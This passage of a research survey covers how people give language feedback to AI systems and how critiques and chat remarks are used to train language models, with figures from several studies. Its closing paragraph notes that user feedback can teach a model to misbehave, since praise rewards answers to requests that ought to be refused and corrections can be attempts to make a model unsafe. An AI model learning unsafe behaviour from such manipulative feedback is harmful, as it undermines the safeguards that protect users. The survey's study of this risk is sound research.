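| Wrong words selected | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words corrected | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Free text led to the most accurate models, but yes-or-no answers did surprisingly well for how little time they took. Marking which words were wrong took longer than answering yes or no and didn't improve either model any further.

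These accuracies are a rough guide, because only ten clips were set aside for the test and the prompt included the user's feedback along with the description. If the user had answered "no", the prompt in effect gave the model the solution, so the results partly measure how well each model could read the feedback rather than how well it had learned to check videos.

To save people the work of writing, the team also had a language model turn the simpler feedback into full sentences. This helped only when people had already supplied the content by correcting the words themselves, in which case Video-LLaVA's accuracy rose from 68% to 82%. With yes-or-no answers, accuracy fell from 65% to 26%, because the language model had to guess what was wrong and often made something up.

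### The four costs of a sentence

A person who gives language feedback has to recall what she wants, find words for it, enter them and check that the system understood. Most studies record only the total time or a single rating, although the effort in each step needs a different remedy.

Recall is the hardest of these to measure separately. People found answering GPT-4's questions less mentally demanding than writing a prompt about their preferences, which suggests that reminders help. But answering questions also takes less wording and typing, so the ratings don't show how much of the difference came from not having to remember.

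The film study gives a rough idea of how long people take to put their preferences into words. After listing their examples, participants described their likes again, taking a median of 152 seconds for 205 characters, or about 16 words a minute if a word is five characters. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) puts ordinary typing at about 40 words a minute. At that speed, the typing would have taken about a minute, leaving a minute and a half for thinking, phrasing and rereading.

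The first descriptions don't show the same pattern. People wrote their likes at about 43 words a minute and their dislikes at about 70, which is implausibly fast for most typists. The timer may have missed some of the work, or combining the median time with the median length may be misleading here. People may also have first written down whatever came to mind, then had to think harder the second time. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* therefore suggests that recalling preferences and putting them into words can take longer than typing, but it can't separate the time spent on each.

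Systems can help users with wording. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) describes a tool that rephrases the prompts users write to build a personal content filter. A similar tool for writing rules suggests synonyms for phrases users have already entered.

The effort of entering words is the easiest kind to measure. *Say What?* (2026), a study of spoken and typed prompts for programming students, cites earlier work in which speech was up to three times faster than typing on mobile devices. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* gives 125 to 175 words a minute for conversational speech. It also argues that people come up with new ideas more slowly than they can speak, so faster entry stops helping past a certain point. This argument is based on other research rather than a new measurement, but the slow second descriptions of films are consistent with it.

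Speed alone doesn't determine which method people prefer. *Say What?* mentions an experiment in which speaking to a system that replied in text seemed very efficient, but people liked it less than other combinations of input and output.

Checking includes noticing and correcting misunderstandings. In *IntenBot* (2026), people gave a robot commands by voice, gaze and pointing. When a spoken command failed, they often spoke more slowly or added details, and the second attempt took about 1 second longer. With methods that relied more on gaze and pointing, the difference was less than half a second. Correcting a mistake took little effort partly because people could see at once when a command had failed. If a robot misreads a preference about hot pans, though, the owner may not find out until the next time she cooks.

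Reading the system's reply takes effort too. *Precision Proactivity* (2025) estimated cognitive load during work with an AI assistant and found it significantly lower in people's prompts than in the assistant's responses, partly because the prompts were shorter. For the same amount of text, the prompts had a slightly higher extraneous load, which comes from how material is presented rather than how difficult it is. A long confirmation could therefore take more effort to read than the original remark took to write.

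In the earlier example of the kitchen robot with six unknown preferences, we assumed that its owner needs 15 seconds to say "keep away from the hot pan, and don't rush" after watching a clip. At 150 words a minute, those nine words take about 4 seconds to speak, which leaves 11 seconds for recall and wording. Typing them at 40 words a minute would take about 14 seconds and bring the total to 25.

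Suppose also that the robot can repeat back what it understood, and that the owner needs 5 seconds to confirm or correct each of the two preferences.

| How she gives the sentence | Time after the clip | Bits per minute, 2-second clip | Bits per minute, 20-second clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks, and the robot understands | 15 seconds | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Types, and the robot understands | 25 seconds | 4.4 | 2.7 |
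| Speaks, and the robot misreads each preference 20% of the time | 15 seconds | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Speaks, then checks what the robot understood | 25 seconds | 4.4 | 2.7 |

A comparison that is 90% reliable gives the robot 6.4 bits a minute when the clips are short, which is more than a typed sentence gives. When the clips are long, it gives only 0.8 bits a minute, far less than a typed sentence. If the robot often misreads the user, checking what she meant more than doubles what it learns per minute, because her corrections restore the full 2 bits. Checking only slows her down if the robot already understands her reliably.

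The benefit also depends on the owner reading what the robot repeats. Zheng and colleagues found that people read an assistant's answer less carefully after it had asked them questions. If she confirms everything without reading it, the robot will become certain of its mistakes, and she will have spent another 10 seconds on each remark.

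## Written critiques in the training of language models

OpenAI's contractors presumably had reasons for how they ranked outputs for InstructGPT, but the rankings didn't record those reasons. A contractor could instead write a critique, such as "the summary leaves out why they argued". A training method then has to turn the critique into a change in the model's behaviour, and researchers first did this by having the model revise its own work.

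### Copying the revised answer

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, used critiques to teach GPT-3 to summarise Reddit posts:

1. A model writes a summary, and a person writes what is wrong with it.
2. The model uses the critique to write 20 revised summaries.
3. A program picks the revision whose meaning is closest to the critique.
4. The researchers train GPT-3 to produce the chosen revision from the post alone.

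The critique is therefore turned into a demonstration that no person had to write. After the model was trained using only 100 critiques, evaluators preferred its summaries to those by the posts' authors 51% of the time. They preferred its summaries to those from a model trained on the unrevised versions 57% of the time, but the standard error was 5 points, so this advantage could be due to chance.

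The method needs a model that can follow a critique. In a test where models had to remove specific offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave exactly the right result 38.5% of the time, and the smaller versions did so less than 9% of the time.

A larger study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), paid annotators to work on 5,000 posts. For each post, they picked the better of two summaries, criticised a third, and wrote an ideal summary themselves. Collecting and evaluating the data cost $40,000. Training on summaries revised using the criticisms worked at least as well as training on the annotators' own summaries, whatever the amount of data.

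The best system combined language feedback with comparisons, and neither kind of feedback did as well alone. A model trained on the revisions wrote 64 summaries, and a reward model trained on the comparisons selected one. Evaluators preferred the selected summary to the annotators' summaries about 50.8% of the time.

The 2022 method chose revisions by matching them to the critique, but it did no better than picking at random once many different annotators wrote the critiques. Asking the model whether each revision had followed the critique worked better, beating a random choice 56% of the time. But taking the longest revision beat a random choice 65% of the time, so some of what evaluators liked may have had little to do with the critiques.

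### Between one bit and a full solution

Song and colleagues add critiques to reinforcement learning, where the usual reward only shows whether an answer was right. On hard problems, that reward contains very little information. Their learner, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, initially solved 0.1% of the problems in one puzzle. At that rate, the reward for an attempt provides about 0.011 bits, and the model needs around 1,000 attempts to get one success to reinforce.

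A full solution would contain far more information, but someone has to be able to write it. A critique can point out a mistake or suggest a fix without solving the whole problem.

Song and colleagues have a model attempt a problem, receive a critique and try again. They judge the training by first attempts, made without critiques, because users want a good answer straight away. Simply rewarding both attempts doesn't reliably improve the first. In Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying, a model trained that way mainly learned to use critiques, solving 64% of the problems with a critique but only 35% without one.

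Their first remedy is self-distillation, which trains the model to give its second answer on the first attempt. The model has to write that answer without mentioning the critique, so it reads like a fresh solution. Each second answer gets a weight:

weight = reward of the second attempt − average reward of the first attempts

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, then gets it right all eight times after critiques. Subtracting the average reward of the first attempts gives each second answer a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the model learns to produce such answers unprompted. It is more common to subtract the average reward of the second attempts, but because the critiques worked every time, that would give 1 − 1 = 0 and the model would learn nothing. If second attempts succeeded 95% of the time, all eight would succeed, and so have zero weight, in 66% of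 groups.

In principle, the training should also correct for the model being unlikely to write these answers without a critique. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, a typical answer's probabilities with and without a critique differed by a factor of about 10⁶². Correcting for such ratios made training unstable, so Song and colleagues left the correction out and accepted some bias.

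Their second remedy, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique:

loss = −log P(critique, given the problem and the attempt)

The program adds this loss to ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts. It is less obvious why this should help, since predicting a critique isn't the same as solving the problem. Intuitively, a model can predict an objection to the third step only if it represents what is wrong with that step. Song and colleagues prove, for a simplified model early in training, that predicting critiques changes internal features that rare rewards would barely affect. They don't prove that these changes lead to better answers.

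A model trained this way can also criticise and revise its own answers after training. Its accuracy improved for a few rounds and then levelled off.

### What the critiques added

Song and colleagues compared both methods with two kinds of reward-only training. In one, the model made a single attempt at each problem. In the other, it received a critique and tried again, but learned only from the rewards. The table gives the scores for first attempts without critiques.

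| Task | Untrained | Reward only, one attempt | Reward only, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME24 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
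| LitBench, from 1 to 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench, from 1 to 10 | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains were largest in two of the puzzles, where the same program generated the training and test problems, and much smaller in mathematics. The MATH500 and AIME24 figures come from models trained on DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 competition problems. With a larger and harder collection, MATH500 scores rose from 55.8%, with reward only, to 59.8% and 63.6%.

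On the story-writing test, LitBench, both methods scored well above reward-only training. But another method, Feedback Descent, which uses critiques to rewrite the model's prompt and leaves the model unchanged, scored 8.25 with only 20 training examples. A better prompt may therefore capture much of what a model learns about story writing from critiques. On the broader WritingBench, the rewritten prompt scored 5.30, below the untrained model. Language models scored the writing in both tests, so the results may not reflect how readers would rate it.

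Binary Matrix is the exception to the claim that reward-only training can't make use of critiques. In this puzzle, the model must find how far each cell in a grid is from the nearest zero. Training with two attempts already raised first-attempt accuracy to 95.0%, and the new methods added less than 3 points. It isn't clear why this puzzle differs. Before training, the model solved 0.1% of the grids even on its second attempt, so the critiques didn't help immediately.

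To test whether the critiques' content mattered, Song and colleagues replaced them on Knights and Knaves and MATH500 with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation did worse on both, so the second chance alone doesn't explain its results. With reward-only training, first attempts at Knights and Knaves were about equally accurate with either kind of feedback, which would be expected if that training passes on little of the critiques' content.

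### How much of the solution the critic gave away

Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, wrote all of these critiques for a learner with 8 billion. The critic could often solve the problem itself, and it was instructed to give concrete hints.

In one published example from Shortest Path, the learner claimed that no route existed. The critique listed every cell on a valid route, and the learner's second attempt followed it. In a mathematics example, the learner added two numbers incorrectly, and the critique gave the right sum, which was the final answer. These critiques were closer to demonstrations than to a person's remark that something looks wrong.

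The critique in a Knights and Knaves puzzle example is more like real criticism, since it objected to circular reasoning and suggested testing assumptions for contradictions. The learner's second attempt gave the right answer, but its written steps never derived it. Self-distillation rewards the answer, so it would also reinforce those steps.

The number of critiques also matters if people are to write them. Each training step used 256 attempts, and the Shortest Path run lasted at least 616 steps, or about 158,000 attempts. Correct first attempts didn't need a revision, so there were fewer critiques than attempts. But if even half the attempts needed one, a person would take about 1,300 hours to write the 79,000 critiques at one minute each.

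Song and colleagues didn't compare critiques with training on the large model's own solutions, so their experiments support only half of the "middle ground" argument, that critiques teach more than a reward does.

In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared critiques with demonstrations for training a model on reasoning problems. They trained the model to reproduce, from the question alone, what it would write with extra context. When that context was a critique of each step in the model's own reasoning, its accuracy was 5.27 points higher than when the context was a reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than with reward-only training. They found that the critiques changed only the parts where the reasoning had failed. A critique can therefore teach more than a demonstration, even though it may contain less information. However, a model wrote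 the critiques in this study.

### How often users say what was wrong

People criticise language models unprompted in ordinary conversations. A user who writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" wants a better plot, but the remark could also teach the model to label its axes next time. Such feedback takes no extra effort, because the user would have written it anyway.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how often users give feedback on a model's answers in two public collections of chats. LMSYS comes from a website where people try out and compare models, and WildChat comes from a free service that people used for everyday tasks. They read 109 conversations and marked each user message that contained feedback on the previous answer.

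| User's message | With feedback in LMSYS | With feedback in WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

These shares are probably too high for chats in general. The LMSYS conversations came from a set in which an earlier team had already found feedback. All the conversations also had at least two user messages, so the sample left out people who gave up or were satisfied after one answer.

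The definition of feedback was also broad, covering praise, rephrasing the request, asking for missing information, saying that the answer was wrong, and saying how to correct it. Only the last explicitly identifies what to change, although a rephrased request or a question can imply it. Negative feedback was frequent in later messages, while praise was rare.

WildFeedback consists of WildChat conversations selected for signs such as user dissatisfaction or requests for correction. It keeps only about 3% of the original conversations, according to *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026).

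### When training on the remarks hurt

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of negative feedback improves training. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that users had complained about, either with the user's complaint as guidance or from the original request alone. The team trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations of each kind and scored them on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

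| Model and source of chats | MT-Bench, without remarks | MT-Bench, with remarks | WildBench, without remarks | WildBench, with remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the remarks raised MT-Bench scores in three of four cases but lowered WildBench scores in all four. Vicuna's WildBench score even fell below its original 26.0.

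Liu and colleagues suggest that the training taught the models to guess at unspoken wishes, which could help with a vague question but do harm when the request is already precise. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The remark helps that user, but a model trained on the revised answer would learn to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. The researchers had a language model sort negative remarks from real chats, and it classified only 47.9% as remarks that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

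Using a language model to find the feedback added further errors. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which found only 36% of the messages with feedback in the conversations they had marked by hand. Of the messages it picked out, 39% contained no feedback.

### Whether the judges missed the improvement

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that user feedback works better than such results suggest, because the language models that judge the answers overlook the improvements. To test this, they took 500 answers to difficult questions and had a model damage each one in four ways. For example, it could remove the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the damaged answers, with or without feedback. One of them, Gemini-3-Flash, had also damaged the answers and written the feedback.

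| Feedback | Fixed by Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, about a third of the benefit came from learning that something was wrong, so a user who can't say how to fix an answer can still help by saying that it's wrong. But the most detailed feedback helped most, especially for the weaker model, which was less able to find the mistake on its own.

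Feedback also helped on 1,000 examples from real chats, raising the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. However, this test favours revisions that used feedback, because it measures whether a revision did what the user's remark requested. The automatic check also agreed poorly with human annotators on real chats, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 on the damaged answers.

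A stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, then compared the two revisions in the cases where only the one with feedback had fixed the problem. For the damaged answers, it chose the fixed version in 55% of Gemini's cases and 81% of Qwen's. For real chats, the figures were 34% and 54%. The remaining cases include ties. The judge did worst on problems that a strong model couldn't fix unaided, and it seemed to favour changes in style over corrections.

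This may explain some of the earlier disappointment with user feedback. Liu and colleagues had also used a model to compare rewritten answers. When the model was given only the original request, it preferred the version that used the user's remark only 19% of the time. When it was also given the remark, the figure was still only 48%, so missing information about what the user wanted can't fully explain the result. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested only revisions. They expect their findings to hold for training but didn't train a model.

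### Learning from the user's next message

Kleine Buening and colleagues did train models on real chats, using a method that doesn't need a separate program to find the feedback. The model calculates how likely each word of an earlier answer was, first from the conversation up to that point and then with the user's next message added as a hint. The difference determines what it learns:

signal for a word = log P(word, given the conversation and the next message) − log P(word, given the conversation)

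For example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The assistant says yes but adds that water is wet, and the user complains. Suppose the first unnecessary word had a probability of 60%, which falls to 6% once the model takes the complaint into account. The signal is log(0.1) = −2.3, so training makes that word less likely. If the user had moved on to an arithmetic question instead, the probabilities would have barely changed and the model would have learned almost nothing.

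They trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, and then separately on the same number of random WildChat conversations.

| Test | Before training | After WildFeedback | After random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
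| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains from selected chats were consistent but small, and random chats slightly hurt mathematics and coding. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. Imitating the answers in the chats can't explain these gains, because training Qwen3-4B to do so cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Older models had written many of those answers, and users were often dissatisfied with them.

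These results are more encouraging than those of Liu and colleagues, but the two studies used different models, training methods and tests. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from learning directly from the user's next message.

The vegan pasta problem disappears if the model learns for only one user. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the adapted model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When they reversed the user's taste after 250 exchanges, the model adapted again. Conversations in WildFeedback average about 3.6 exchanges, so 50 exchanges would take a real person about 14 conversations. Adaptation would probably take longer than that, since real users don't comment on style every time.

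Learning from users can also teach a model to misbehave. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users thanked the model for answering questions it should have refused, so they concentrated on negative feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues use praise too, and acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt to make the model unsafe.
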